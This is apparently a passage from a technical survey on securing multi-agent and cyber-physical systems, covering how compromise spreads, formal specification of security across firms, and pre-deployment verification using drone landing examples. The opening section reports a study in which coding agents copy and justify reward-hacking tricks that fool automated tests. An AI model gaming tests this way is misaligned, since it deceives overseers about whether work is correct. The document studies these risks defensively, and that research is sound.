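When few agents are compromised, chance affects whether the compromise spreads. If the number of agents that each one converts follows a Poisson distribution with mean *R* = 1.2, an outbreak that starts from a single agent still dies out about 69 per cent of the time. A tester who releases one compromised agent and sees the outbreak die out has therefore not shown that the group is safe.

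Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived *R* for agents that learn from each other's code. Suppose an agent sees *k* earlier submissions. Let θ₁ be its chance of producing a cheat when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u*₀ its chance of writing passing code when none is. If a small share *x* of submissions are cheats, the agent sees one with probability of about *kx*. The share of cheats among the next passing submissions is then about *kxθ₁*/*u*₀, which gives

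*R* = *kθ₁*/*u*₀.

With *k* = 5, θ₁ = 0.12 and *u*₀ = 0.5, *R* is 1.2. Reducing θ₁ to 0.08 lowers *R* to 0.8. Raising *u*₀ to 0.75 instead also lowers it to 0.8, because cheats then make up a smaller share of the solutions. A reviewer that blocks a third of the cheats and accepts all honest solutions has the same effect. If it also rejects a third of the honest solutions, the proportion of cheats doesn't change and *R* remains 1.2.

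*R* varies with the agents and the code they see. Hu and colleagues trained small models that learned to fool an automated test, then showed the code those models wrote to other models. After seeing ten examples of the most contagious trick, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1 per cent. But when GPT-5.5 received error messages, it used the trick on 25 per cent of the tasks it had initially failed.

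*R* can also rise as a cheat spreads. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, comments that justified a cheat became more common and more persuasive as agents passed the code along. Hu and colleagues estimated that *R* exceeded 1 when the code included such comments. The simple model also doesn't account for a group eventually running out of agents to convert, so it describes the start of an outbreak better than the end.

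### Adaptation that isolates, patches or recovers

Adaptation can also lower *R*. If a compromised agent converts 0.3 others per hour and stays active for four hours, *R* is 1.2. Isolating it after 2 hours 40 minutes reduces *R* to 0.8. Patching leaves fewer agents to convert, so making a third of the agents immune also reduces *R* from 1.2 to 0.8.

Warnings from honest agents had a similar effect in Vaid's experiments. When the record had no labels, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record carried a label marking the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. A warning therefore needs to reach the group before an automatic check approves the cheat.

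Machines can also switch away from a compromised input. TAS-S built a navigation system that compares satellite positions with estimates from cameras and motion sensors. If the two disagree, it stops using the satellite data. This protects the vehicle and any neighbours that would have reacted to its wrong movements. The researchers tested the system on recorded road data.

Isolation can help an attacker who makes honest members look suspicious, because excluding honest members can lower the number of traitors the group can tolerate.

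Recovery is harder when members have trained a model together. Removing the attacker leaves its influence in the model, because the honest members' later updates all started from the poisoned parameters. The surest remedy is to return to a copy from before the attack and repeat the later rounds without the attacker. This requires identifying the attacker, but Nijsse and colleagues point out that privacy methods that hide individual updates from the server also prevent it from inspecting them for poison.

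## Specifying security across system boundaries

The defences described so far work only under certain conditions. Byzantine agreement without signatures needs more than two-thirds of the members to be honest, and restrictiveness needs machines that accept every input. If one company owns every machine, its engineers can check these conditions. If several companies own the machines, each has to tell the others what it relies on and what it offers in return.

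### What a specification has to contain

A specification that covers other people's systems needs five parts. The table gives an example of each for the shared landing site.

| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | What passes between the systems | Requests, clearances and position reports |
| Environmental assumptions | What must be true of everything else | Radio messages arrive within one second |
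| Adversary model | Who may interfere, and how | An employee of firm B can watch the sky and read the schedule, but cannot alter the controller |
| Guarantee | What the system promises | At most one drone is on the pad |
| Failure response | What happens if an assumption fails | If messages arrive late, the controller grants no new clearances |

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as a bridge between a model and the real machine. If the model meets the guarantee and the assumptions hold, the real machine meets it too. If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct for the model but no longer establishes anything about the machine. An assumption must therefore be specific enough to test. "The environment behaves reasonably" is too vague, because nobody could tell when it had failed.

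A survey collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical processes. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often vague, and assumptions about neural networks were rarely stated. The attack on shared perception exploited assumptions of both kinds. The survey left out security research, so it does not measure how well security researchers describe adversaries.

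### Rules about single runs

Engineers can write many guarantees in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how a run unfolds step by step. Sogokon and colleagues list its usual operators: □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", U "until" and X "in the next step". The rule that firm A's drone may not land without a current clearance becomes

□(land_A → clear_A).

Here land_A is true when the drone touches down, and clear_A is true while it holds a current clearance. The arrow means "if … then". At every step of the run, if the drone touches down, it must hold a current clearance.

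The formula does not specify whose record of the clearance counts. If the controller withdraws a clearance and the message is lost, the clearance remains in the drone's records but not in the controller's. Each company could prove the formula for its own meaning of clear_A and still disagree with the other about whether the drone was allowed to land. One remedy is a clearance that expires after 30 seconds unless the controller renews it. If a withdrawal message is lost, the drone can then rely on the withdrawn clearance for at most 30 seconds, provided the two clocks keep time.

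The landing rule is a safety property, which forbids something bad, so a recording of one bad landing proves a violation. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. For example, □(request_A → ◇answer_A) means every request eventually gets an answer. No finite recording can disprove it, because the answer might still come.

LTL counts steps, whereas aircraft move continuously. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds real time and measured quantities. If drones A and B must always stay at least five metres apart, the formula is

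□[0,∞) dist(A, B) ≥ 5.

The brackets give the period, which here starts now and has no end. Replacing ◇answer_A with ◇[0,120] answer_A sets a deadline of 120 seconds, so a recording can now show a violation. STL can also measure by how much a run meets or misses a requirement. The margin is two metres if the drones' closest approach is seven metres, and minus one if it is four. A two-metre margin is not enough if the position readings could be wrong by three metres.

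Other logics describe what systems could achieve. Alternating-time temporal logic can express that some participants can prevent a failure by cooperating. An engineer could use it to require that firm A's drone and the controller can together keep the pad rule, whatever firm B's drone does.

### Why these logics cannot state secrecy

LTL and STL both evaluate one run at a time, so they cannot express secrecy. The drones that learned to use the approach nearest the customer illustrate why. The table shows which runs are possible before and after learning if there are only two districts.

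| Customer's district | Drone arrives from | Random approach | Nearest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | Possible | Possible |
| North | East | Possible | Impossible |
| East | North | Possible | Impossible |
| East | East | Possible | Possible |

Only the random version keeps the district secret. A trace property that accepts the random version must accept all four of its runs, so it also accepts the nearest-approach version, whose two runs are among those four. No trace property can therefore accept the random version and reject the nearest-approach version. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument with a small circuit that has a secret input.

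A trace property can still enforce secrecy indirectly. "Always arrive from the north" would hide the district, but it would also forbid the random version, which hides it just as well in this example.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, solved this problem by evaluating the whole set of runs. A hyperproperty **H** is a collection of sets of runs, where each set represents an acceptable system. A system with the set of runs *S* satisfies **H** if *S* ∈ **H**, whereas it satisfies a trace property *P* if *S* ⊆ *P*. In the example, **H** can include the set of all four runs and exclude the set of two.

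Every trace property *P* can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of *P*, so both kinds of requirement fit into one framework. Clarkson and Schneider classify access control as a trace property, but every information-flow rule they examined was a hyperproperty. Availability can be either. A requirement that the average response time in each run be under a second is a trace property. If the limit applies to the average over all runs, the requirement is a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

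### Noninterference in HyperLTL

Clarkson and Schneider did not provide a logic for writing hyperproperties. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds names for runs to LTL. A version of noninterference for the landing site is

∀π ∀π′: □(in_π = in_π′) → □(seen_π = seen_π′).

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀π ∀π′ | Take any two runs of the system and call them π and π′ |
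| in_π | The public inputs in run π, such as the wind and other drones' requests |
| □(in_π = in_π′) | The public inputs are the same in both runs at every step |
| → | If that is so, then |
| seen_π | Everything firm B can observe in run π |
| □(seen_π = seen_π′) | Firm B observes the same things in both runs at every step |

The customer's address does not appear in the formula, so the address may differ between the runs. If the formula holds, changing only the address does not change what firm B sees.

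This version, known as observational determinism, still holds after refinement because any two remaining runs were in the original system and had already passed the comparison. It would therefore also hold after learning that only stops the drones from using some of their options. However, it rejects the random approach, since two runs with the same public inputs can look different by chance. Generalised noninterference accepts the random approach but requires a third run to exist, which refinement or learning may remove.

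Most systems have to reveal something. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a password checker, which must reveal whether a password is correct. At the landing site, firm B needs to know when the pad is busy, so the formula becomes

∀π ∀π′: □(in_π = in_π′ ∧ busy_π = busy_π′) → □(seen_π = seen_π′).

The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula compares only runs in which the pad is busy at the same times, so it allows firm B to infer whatever it can from those times, such as a distant address from a long gap between flights.

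HyperLTL can also express a limit on how much information leaks. For a deterministic system with equally likely secrets, a limit of *n* bits means that no 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs may all look different from one another. With a limit of one bit, no three such runs may all look different. Drones that always used the nearest of three approaches would break the one-bit limit, because each district would look different.

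HyperLTL has no probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a partial preference for one approach from an even choice. Finkbeiner lists later logics that can, including HyperPCTL.

### Systems without a common clock

HyperLTL compares runs in lock-step, matching the first step of one run with the first step of another, and so on. Separate companies' machines have no shared steps because their processors run at different speeds and radio delays vary.

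Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*, describe a program that produces the same sequence of outputs whatever its secret is, but for one value of the secret performs an extra internal step first. The outputs might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with the first secret | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the second secret | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

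The difference in outputs at step 2 counts as a leak in HyperLTL. Asynchronous HyperLTL allows runs to "stutter", or repeat a state before moving on. Repeating the first state of the upper run makes the two rows match. The asynchronous version of observational determinism requires that any two runs with the same public input can be made to match by stuttering.

Whether that definition is right depends on the adversary. Stretching a run ignores delays, so the asynchronous version would accept the program even if an observer with an accurate clock could detect the extra step. Clarkson and colleagues give a similar warning about a program that only counts down from a secret number. It displays nothing secret, but someone who times it learns the number. The adversary model should therefore state whether observers can measure time, and how accurately.

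Asynchronous requirements are also harder to check. No algorithm can decide every case, even for systems with a finite number of states.

### Contracts for a drone and a landing site

A contract splits a specification between a component and its surroundings. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) defines a contract as a set of assumptions paired with a guarantee. A component meets the contract if the guarantee holds whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumptions.

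The assumptions must be possible to satisfy. If the landing site's contract assumed that radio messages were never delayed, no real environment would satisfy that assumption, and every controller would meet the contract. Incer and colleagues call a contract compatible if at least one environment satisfies its assumptions, and consistent if at least one component can implement it.

The following contracts seem reasonable.

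| | Drone | Landing site |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The site's messages arrive unaltered within one second | Drones' messages arrive unaltered within one second. Each drone reports its position every second and lands only with a current clearance |
| Guarantees | It reports its position every second and lands only with a current clearance | It grants a clearance only if no other is current and no drone reports being on the pad. A clearance ends when its holder reports leaving the pad |

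The drone's guarantees match what the site assumes about drones, so an engineer might conclude that only one drone can be on the pad at a time. Now suppose an adversary controls firm B's drone:

1. Firm B's drone receives a clearance and lands.
2. It stays on the pad but reports that it has left, so its clearance ends.
3. The site sees no other clearance and no drone reporting from the pad, so it clears firm A's drone.
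4. Firm A's drone lands on top of firm B's.

Nobody broke a contract. Both drones landed with current clearances and reported their positions every second, and the site followed its own rule. But the contracts did not require the reported positions to be correct. A faulty satellite receiver could cause the same crash without an adversary.

### When an assumption fails

One repair is for each drone to guarantee that its reported position is accurate to within a metre, and for the site to assume this. The site could then guarantee that only one drone would be on the pad. That guarantee would no longer apply once a drone reported a false position, just as McLean's kind of specification no longer applies when a drone sends nothing. According to *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), investigators can trace a violated assumption to the component that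 should have guaranteed it, but cannot tell whether the component that relied on it also failed. Such tracing helps to assign responsibility after a crash but does not prevent one.

A stronger specification would state what the site still guarantees when its assumptions fail. For example, the operator could install a sensor that detects whether the pad is occupied, and the controller could withhold all clearances while the sensor's readings conflict with the reports.

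| Conditions | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|
| Reports are true and the sensor works | One drone at a time, and an answer to every request within two minutes |
| A report is false but the sensor works | One drone at a time |
| A report is false and the sensor fails | None |

A drone that sends false reports can no longer cause a crash by itself, but it can close the pad by falsely reporting that it is there. The operator has protected the pad rule but made the pad less available. Writing the levels down lets the delivery firms see this tradeoff before they sign.

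### Contracts for secrets and changing systems

Contracts built from trace properties cannot guarantee secrecy. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2020) presented the first theory of interfaces designed to ensure system-wide security properties. Incer and colleagues' hypercontracts allow any hyperproperty as an assumption or guarantee.

Their theory includes an operation called the quotient, which takes the requirement for the whole system and the contracts of the existing parts, and yields the most permissive contract a new part can have if the system is to meet that requirement. For the landing site, the requirement would be that firm B learns no addresses, and the existing parts would be the drones. The quotient would describe everything the controller must avoid revealing. If the drones' flight paths already reveal the addresses, no controller can meet the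 requirement, so the firms must change the drones.

Specification is also harder when systems adapt. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) argues that existing contract methods apply only to systems with a fixed architecture, but cars constantly meet and separate. The paper treats traffic as a combination of small groups of vehicles that are near each other or can see each other.

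For components that learn, *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) requires a contract to hold throughout learning, not just in one configuration, and introduces a "contract robustness margin" for this purpose. In the platoon example, if every car must have a gain of at most 1, a car that starts at 0.9 can safely adapt as long as learning never raises its gain by more than 0.1.

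### What resists formalisation

Some requirements are hard to express in any logic. Traffic law requires drivers to take "reasonable care", and Sogokon and colleagues note that its meaning depends on social norms that may change. The driving-technology company Mobileye replaced the phrase with five mathematically defined rules, such as not hitting another car from behind. Critics objected that the rules keep a car from being to blame for an accident but do not necessarily prevent one.

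The scale of the task is another obstacle. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words. Researchers who wanted to check a drone's control system against them formalised only three short passages, because translating the whole document was not feasible.

For swarms, stating the goal may be easier than dividing it into requirements for each member. Engineers can require a group of drones to search an area and stay in radio contact, but this behaviour comes from the drones' interactions, and the requirement does not specify what each drone should do. Neural networks present a similar problem, because a formal rule that a car must avoid collisions does not specify what its camera software should output for each image.

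Requirements also change while systems are in use, but established aviation standards assume that engineers can settle them before a system enters service. The size of a change in wording is a poor guide to its effect. For example, changing the landing site's clearance period from 30 to 300 seconds adds only one digit, but a lost message could then leave a drone with wrong information for five minutes.

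Incomplete specifications sometimes produce a warning. Suppose engineers require a warehouse robot never to touch a wall and use a program to construct a suitable controller. The program may report that none exists, because the specification omits the assumption that walls stay still, and a moving wall could always hit the robot. The gap in the landing contracts is more dangerous because it produces no warning, and every check succeeds until a drone sends false information.

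The social side of security is even harder to specify. In a disaster, ambulance crews, volunteers and drone operators may need to share the locations of injured people. Engineers can specify encryption and access rights, but the organisations' trust in one another with the data depends on their experience and politics, and can disappear without any change to the software. Finkbeiner observes that privacy and fairness arguably fall within the general definition of hyperproperties, yet no single specification language covers them all.

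### Should some requirements stay informal?

Informal wording leaves room for judgement, which a precise rule can remove. For example, a driverless car that must never come near a pedestrian could wait indefinitely at a crowded market square, where a careful human driver would edge forward. A precise rule written too early may require the wrong behaviour, and proving that the system follows it would then give false confidence.

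Formal rules can also be hard to read for the people responsible for them. Sogokon and colleagues cite the requirement that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors, which fits in one English sentence but needs an unwieldy LTL formula. NASA's FRET tool lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English that has an exact meaning, and helps translate them into logic.

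Sogokon and colleagues argue that without a specification it is difficult or impossible to judge whether a system works as intended. If the specification is imprecise, a manufacturer may satisfy its own interpretation and later find that the regulator interpreted it differently. Human drivers manage with vague rules partly because a driving instructor interprets them and watches for violations. Someone must do the same for machines before engineers can verify their behaviour.

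Specifications most need to be precise where one company's system meets another's. Two firms that interpret "current clearance" differently can cause a crash even if each applies its own interpretation consistently, and an adversary can look for such disagreements. The firms should formalise the messages, their timing and the assumptions they make about each other. They can leave broader aims, such as being considerate to residents, in ordinary language if they name someone to decide what those aims require in practice.

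### Current practice

Researchers who use formal methods for robots mostly rely on temporal logic. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi et al., 2025) covers 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Ninety used temporal logic to specify properties, and another 21 used probabilistic temporal logic. Model checking, which automatically explores a model's possible behaviour, appeared in 130 papers, compared with 24 for run-time verification. The search terms named both methods, so the review may overstate how common they are relative to others.

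The survey has no separate category for hyperproperties or contracts, so it does not measure how often robotics researchers specify secrecy or divide responsibilities between organisations. Thirty-one papers in the survey applied formal methods to a component based on machine learning or similar AI, and the number of such papers has grown since 2018. Formal specifications are still unusual outside research. According to Sogokon and colleagues, industry commonly writes specifications in carefully worded prose, and certification usually depends on extensive simulation and testing.

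## What proof and testing can establish before deployment

Once engineers have a specification, they can try to show that a system meets it before deployment. Static verification does this by proving that a fixed model meets a fixed specification. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) note in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that many real systems are too complex to verify directly, so engineers verify a simplified model or run large numbers of simulated tests.

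### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. It starts from the initial states, works out every possible next state, and repeats until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule being checked, it lists the steps that led there.

In a model of the landing site, a state would record where each drone is, what it last reported and who holds a clearance. If the engineer lets drones report only their true positions, the model checker finds no crash under the two landing contracts. It finds the crash between firm A's and firm B's drones if the engineer has also thought to let a drone report that it has left the pad when it is still there.

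TLA+ is a widely used language for such models. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed it, and Amazon, Intel and Microsoft have used it. According to *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022), model checking works only on finite instances, such as a site with exactly three drones. To get a result for any number of drones, engineers can instead write a proof in TLA+'s proof system.

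### Inductive invariants

Such proofs usually rely on an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. The engineer proposes a set and shows three things:

1. The set contains every initial state.
2. The set contains no unsafe state.
3. No step leads from inside the set to outside it.

*Real Arithmetic in TLAPM* (Gunasekera, Sogokon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two quantities, *x* and *y*. At each step, *x* becomes (2/3)*x* + (1/2)*y*, and *y* becomes (1/2)*x* − (1/3)*y*. The system can start at any point where *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1, and the goal is to prove that *x* always stays between −1 and 1.

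The requirement is not an inductive invariant. The state *x* = 1, *y* = 1 satisfies it, but the next value of *x* is about 1.17. The system never reaches that state, but assuming only −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 does not rule it out. The disc *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant. It contains every initial state, and *x* is between −1 and 1 everywhere inside it. After one step, *x*² + *y*² becomes (25*x*² + 12*xy* + 13*y*²)/36 in terms of the old values, which is at most 77 per cent of its previous value, so no step leaves the disc. This calculation covers infinitely many states, which no program could check one by one.

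The same method works for continuous motion. In another of Gunasekera and colleagues' examples, a weight bounces on a spring, and a damper switches on if the weight's position *x* falls to −2. The weight's velocity is *y*, which changes at rate −*x*. The weight starts with *x* between −0.5 and 0.5 and *y* between 1 and 1.5. The quantity *x*² + *y*² never changes, because its rate of change is 2*xy* − 2*yx* = 0. It starts between 1 and 2.5 and would have to be at least 4 for *x* to reach −2, so the damper never switches on. This proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion. Sogokon and Suri, in *Autonomous Systems*, note that a computer can always decide whether a system can leave a proposed set, provided polynomials describe both the set and the motion.

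TLA+ could already express statements about real numbers, but its proof manager could not prove them automatically. As part of the TAS-S project, Gunasekera and colleagues extended the proof manager to translate such statements for the automatic solver Z3. Z3 then proved that the spring's invariant contained every initial state and no unsafe one. The extension handles only polynomials, which is a drawback for drones because equations for turning usually involve sines and cosines. The proofs also depend on Z3 being correct. The standard proof manager still could not check proofs with real numbers in November 2024, according to Helwer (2024), in *Defining linearity of integrals using Temporal Logic of Actions*.

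### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function *B* that is zero or less in every initial state, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. A system that has one cannot reach an unsafe state from any initial state. For the spring, *B* = *x*² + *y*² − 3 works because it starts at −0.5 or less, stays constant as the spring moves, and is at least 1 in the unsafe states, where *x* is −2 or less.

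Engineers usually search for a certificate by choosing a polynomial with unknown coefficients and using a solver to find them. TAS-S describes this search as inherently difficult. The traditional method expresses the certificate's conditions through sums of squares, which cannot be negative, but it is prone to numerical errors. In 2024, TAS-S was still developing an alternative that uses linear programming, which is numerically more robust and produces certificates that a separate program can check.

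For two drones that must stay at least five metres apart, a natural candidate certificate is *B* = 25 − *d*², where *d* is the distance between them in metres. Whether *B* increases depends on how both drones steer, so neither firm can check the certificate from its own design alone.

### Checking secrecy with two copies

Invariants and barrier certificates concern single runs, but secrecy requires a comparison of runs. Self-composition gets round this by treating two copies of a program as one larger program. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) gives the general form:

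{low = low′} *C*; *C*′ {low = low′}.

Here *C* is the program, *C*′ is a copy with every variable renamed, and "low" stands for the public variables. If the public variables match at the start, they must match after both copies have run, even if the secrets differ. A single run of the combined program contains one run of each copy, so an ordinary verification tool can check the requirement.

In the landing site example, one copy would deliver to the northern district and the other to the eastern district, with the same wind and the same requests from other drones. If the drones always use the nearest approach, firm B sees a drone arrive from the north in one copy and from the east in the other, so the check fails.

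*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) applies the method to a password checker. Both copies receive the same guess, but it is the correct password in only one of them. The outputs differ, so verification fails. The engineer has to add an exception for what the program must reveal, like the formula that lets firm B see when the pad is busy.

The method is simple to state but often hard to automate. The 2015 paper quotes Terauchi and Aiken, who found that existing tools could not verify many realistic programs this way and saw strong reasons not to expect improvement. They blamed the redundancy of running the same program twice.

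Aligning the two copies makes the proof easier. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) gives the example of a program with two loops, in which a secret determines when the program moves from the first loop to the second. If one copy runs to the end before the other starts, the tool has to work out exactly what the program computes before it can compare the results. If the copies run side by side, and one can wait while the other changes loops, their results match at every step, so the tool only has to prove that they stay equal.

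Two copies can test observational determinism, but not generalised noninterference, which also requires a third run to exist.

### Two stable systems that are unstable together

All these methods can examine a whole system at once. Separate firms would rather verify their own machines and combine the results, but that approach can fail even in a very simple case.

Let *x* be the error in drone A's speed and *y* the error in drone B's. Each drone corrects its own error and also reacts to the other's:

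*x*′ = −*x* + *ay*
*y*′ = −*y* + *ax*

Here *x*′ and *y*′ are rates of change, and *a* is the strength of the reaction. If drone B holds its speed, *y* is zero and *x*′ = −*x*, so drone A's error decays to zero whatever the value of *a*. Likewise, drone B's error decays to zero if drone A holds its speed.

Adding the equations for the drones flying together gives (*x* + *y*)′ = (*a* − 1)(*x* + *y*). The combined error shrinks if *a* is less than 1 and grows if *a* is more than 1. The difference between the errors shrinks for any positive *a*. The table shows drone A's error if both drones start with an error of 1.

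| Time | Drone A with *y* held at zero | Together, *a* = 0.5 | Together, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 20.1 |

Tests of one drone at a time would give the same result for *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 2.

### Circular proofs and the small-gain condition

Assume-guarantee proof is the established way to combine results about components. As Rushby describes it, engineers verify that component A guarantees *p* if its environment provides *q*, and that component B guarantees *q* if its environment provides *p*. They then conclude, "under various technical conditions", that A and B together guarantee both *p* and *q*.

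Without those conditions, the argument is circular. For example, the claim that drone A's error stays within some limit if drone B's does is true for every value of *a*, and so is the matching claim about drone B. But at *a* = 2, both errors grow without limit. Both claims are still true, because each covers only the case where the other drone's error stays within its limit.

One way to avoid the circular reasoning is to show that neither drone can be the first to fail. Suppose both errors start between −1 and 1, and *a* = 0.5. Before drone A's error can exceed 1, it must reach 1 while drone B's is still at most 1. Then *x*′ is at most −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so drone A's error is shrinking. The same argument works at −1 and for drone B. The square in which both errors are between −1 and 1 is therefore an inductive invariant. At *a* = 2 the argument fails, because *x*′ can be as high as 1 when drone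 A's error reaches 1.

Another way is to measure how much each component amplifies what it receives. Suppose both errors start at 1, and let *X* and *Y* be the largest sizes they reach by some later time. For positive *a*, each equation taken alone gives a limit:

*X* ≤ 1 + *aY* and *Y* ≤ 1 + *aX*.

Substituting the second into the first gives (1 − *a*²)*X* ≤ 1 + *a*. If *a* is less than 1, then *X* ≤ 1/(1 − *a*), however long the drones fly. At *a* = 0.5 the limit is 2, which is valid but loose, since the true maximum is 1. At *a* = 2 the left side is negative, so the inequality gives no limit.

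A disturbance that travels from drone A to drone B and back is multiplied by both drones' gains, which measure how strongly each reacts to the other. The loop is stable if the product of the gains is less than 1, which is called the small-gain condition. The gains need not be equal. If A has a gain of 2 and B has a gain of 0.3, the product is 0.6 and the pair is stable.

The condition lets each firm publish only a limit on its drone's gain and keep the rest of its design private. If both promise a gain of at most 0.9, the product of the gains is at most 0.81. An adversary who raises drone B's gain to 2 could bring the product to 1.8 and destabilise the pair without altering drone A.

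The condition can also reject safe designs. If drone B reacts in the opposite direction, so that *x*′ = −*x* + 2*y* and *y*′ = −*y* − 2*x*, both errors decay to zero even though the product of the gains is 4.

### Finding the assumptions

Rushby points out that assume-guarantee proof takes unusual foresight when different people design the components, because each designer has to guess what the other will need. He suggests designing one component first and then finding the weakest assumptions under which it works correctly.

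Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, two identical processors that receive the same input and compare their answers. If the answers differ, the pair shuts down. The obvious danger is that both processors are faulty and give the same wrong answer. Rushby used a model checker to try to prove that every answer the pair delivers is correct. Each time the checker found a counterexample, he added an assumption that excluded it and ran the checker again.

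In one counterexample, both processors worked correctly, but the wiring that distributes the input sent each a different wrong value, and the two values happened to produce the same answer. Designers can prevent this by having the processors compare their inputs as well as their answers. The model checker found the case because Rushby had left the calculation unspecified. If he had used "add 1" as a stand-in, as engineers often do, different inputs would always have given different answers, and the model checker would not have found the problem.

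Rushby sets some of the remaining cases aside because they need two faults at once, which rarely happens by accident. An adversary could cause both faults deliberately, so that reason does not justify excluding those cases from a security analysis.

### Too many states, and questions no algorithm can settle

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drones. Ten drones with eight modes each, such as waiting, descending and landed, have 8¹⁰ joint states, or about 1.07 billion. A model checker that examined a million states per second would need about 18 minutes to check them all. With twenty drones it would need more than 36,000 years. Checking secrecy among ten drones by self-composition, which compares two copies of the system, can be as hard as the twenty-drone case because the two copies together have 8²⁰ joint states.

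A faster computer cannot solve every problem of this kind. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman considered systems that record which rights each user has over each file, with commands that can add or remove rights and create new users and files. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether someone could eventually obtain a right they should not have. Their proof uses the table of rights to imitate an arbitrary computer program, with each new user serving as another cell of memory. The forbidden right appears exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the right will appear could also decide whether any program stops, which is known to be impossible.

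If the commands cannot create anything, there are finitely many possible tables, and a model checker can in principle explore them all. Similarly, Spera's closure is quick to compute because its list of capabilities is fixed and nothing on it is ever withdrawn. AI agents that can start new agents and give them permissions are closer to the difficult case, where commands can create things.

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can always tell whether a property holds for groups of every size, so this question is also undecidable. These results rule out a method that works for every system, but engineers can still prove many particular systems secure.

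Learned components and unknown newcomers cause a different problem, because there may be no fixed model to check. Leahy and colleagues observe that designers cannot model aspects of an environment they do not know about. Reporting on an earlier series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Assured Autonomy* that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context, including the assumed threats, and is never final.

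### Abstraction and cutoffs

Abstraction reduces the number of states by leaving out detail. For the pad rule, it may be enough to record whether each drone is on the pad, which reduces 1.07 billion joint states to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the drones are identical, an engineer can instead keep all eight modes and count how many drones are in each. This gives 19,448 combinations. A compromised drone no longer behaves like the others, so the engineer has to track it separately, which raises the total to 91,520.

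An abstract model must allow everything the real system can do. It may also allow more, but then the model checker can report violations that could never happen. A proof of the pad rule still carries over to the real system, but a proof of generalised noninterference may not, because of the refinement paradox.

A component's specification can serve as its abstraction. O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019), in *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, describe two projects, one on large swarms of simple robots and one on small swarms of autonomous sea vessels. They first verified each machine's design against its specification, then verified the swarm using only the combined specifications.

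Sometimes a proof for a small group covers groups of every size. A cutoff is a group size such that, if the property holds for groups up to that size, it holds for all larger ones. Suppose the landing controller grants a clearance only when no other drone holds one and no other drone reports being on the pad. If two of fifty drones occupy the pad together in some run, we can delete everything the other 48 did, and each remaining clearance is still allowed, because removing drones can only remove reasons to refuse. The same violation could therefore happen with two drones, so checking two is enough.

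A small change to the rule can invalidate the cutoff. If the controller instead treats the pad as empty when three drones report that it is, three drones sending false reports can cause a crash that two cannot, and a check of two drones would miss it. For the same reason, testing AI agents in pairs can miss dangers that require three agents.

### Proving a safe envelope

Engineers can allow for adaptation by proving that a system is safe for every setting within certain limits. In the two-drone example, the proof that neither error can be the first to leave the range from −1 to 1 works for any reaction strength up to 0.9, because *x*′ is then at most −0.1 at the upper edge. The strength can differ between the drones and change from moment to moment. Because one invariant covers all these settings, it also rules out the instability that can arise from alternating between two stable modes.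 The drones can therefore learn without a new proof, as long as something keeps both strengths at or below 0.9.

Conditions can still move outside the limits. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) propose SAVE, a method for updating a system's model and guarantees when this happens. They tested it on a simulated autonomous ship that had to avoid two types of vessel. SAVE divides the ship's surroundings into situations, such as "few vessels, short time to collision", and estimates the probability of moving from each one to another or to a failure. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of failure within the next 50 situations. If the chance is too high, SAVE excludes the most dangerous situation, here by having the ship make an emergency stop, and recalculates.

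The researchers randomly changed the probabilities to create 20 variants in which the unmodified ship broke at least one limit. SAVE brought the ship back within its limits in 14 of them. The limits were extremely loose, requiring only that the chance of having too little time to avoid a collision be below 99 per cent and the chance of a near-catastrophic approach be below 95 per cent. The experiment shows that a system can recalculate its guarantees after conditions change, but the guarantees in this case were too weak to protect a real ship.

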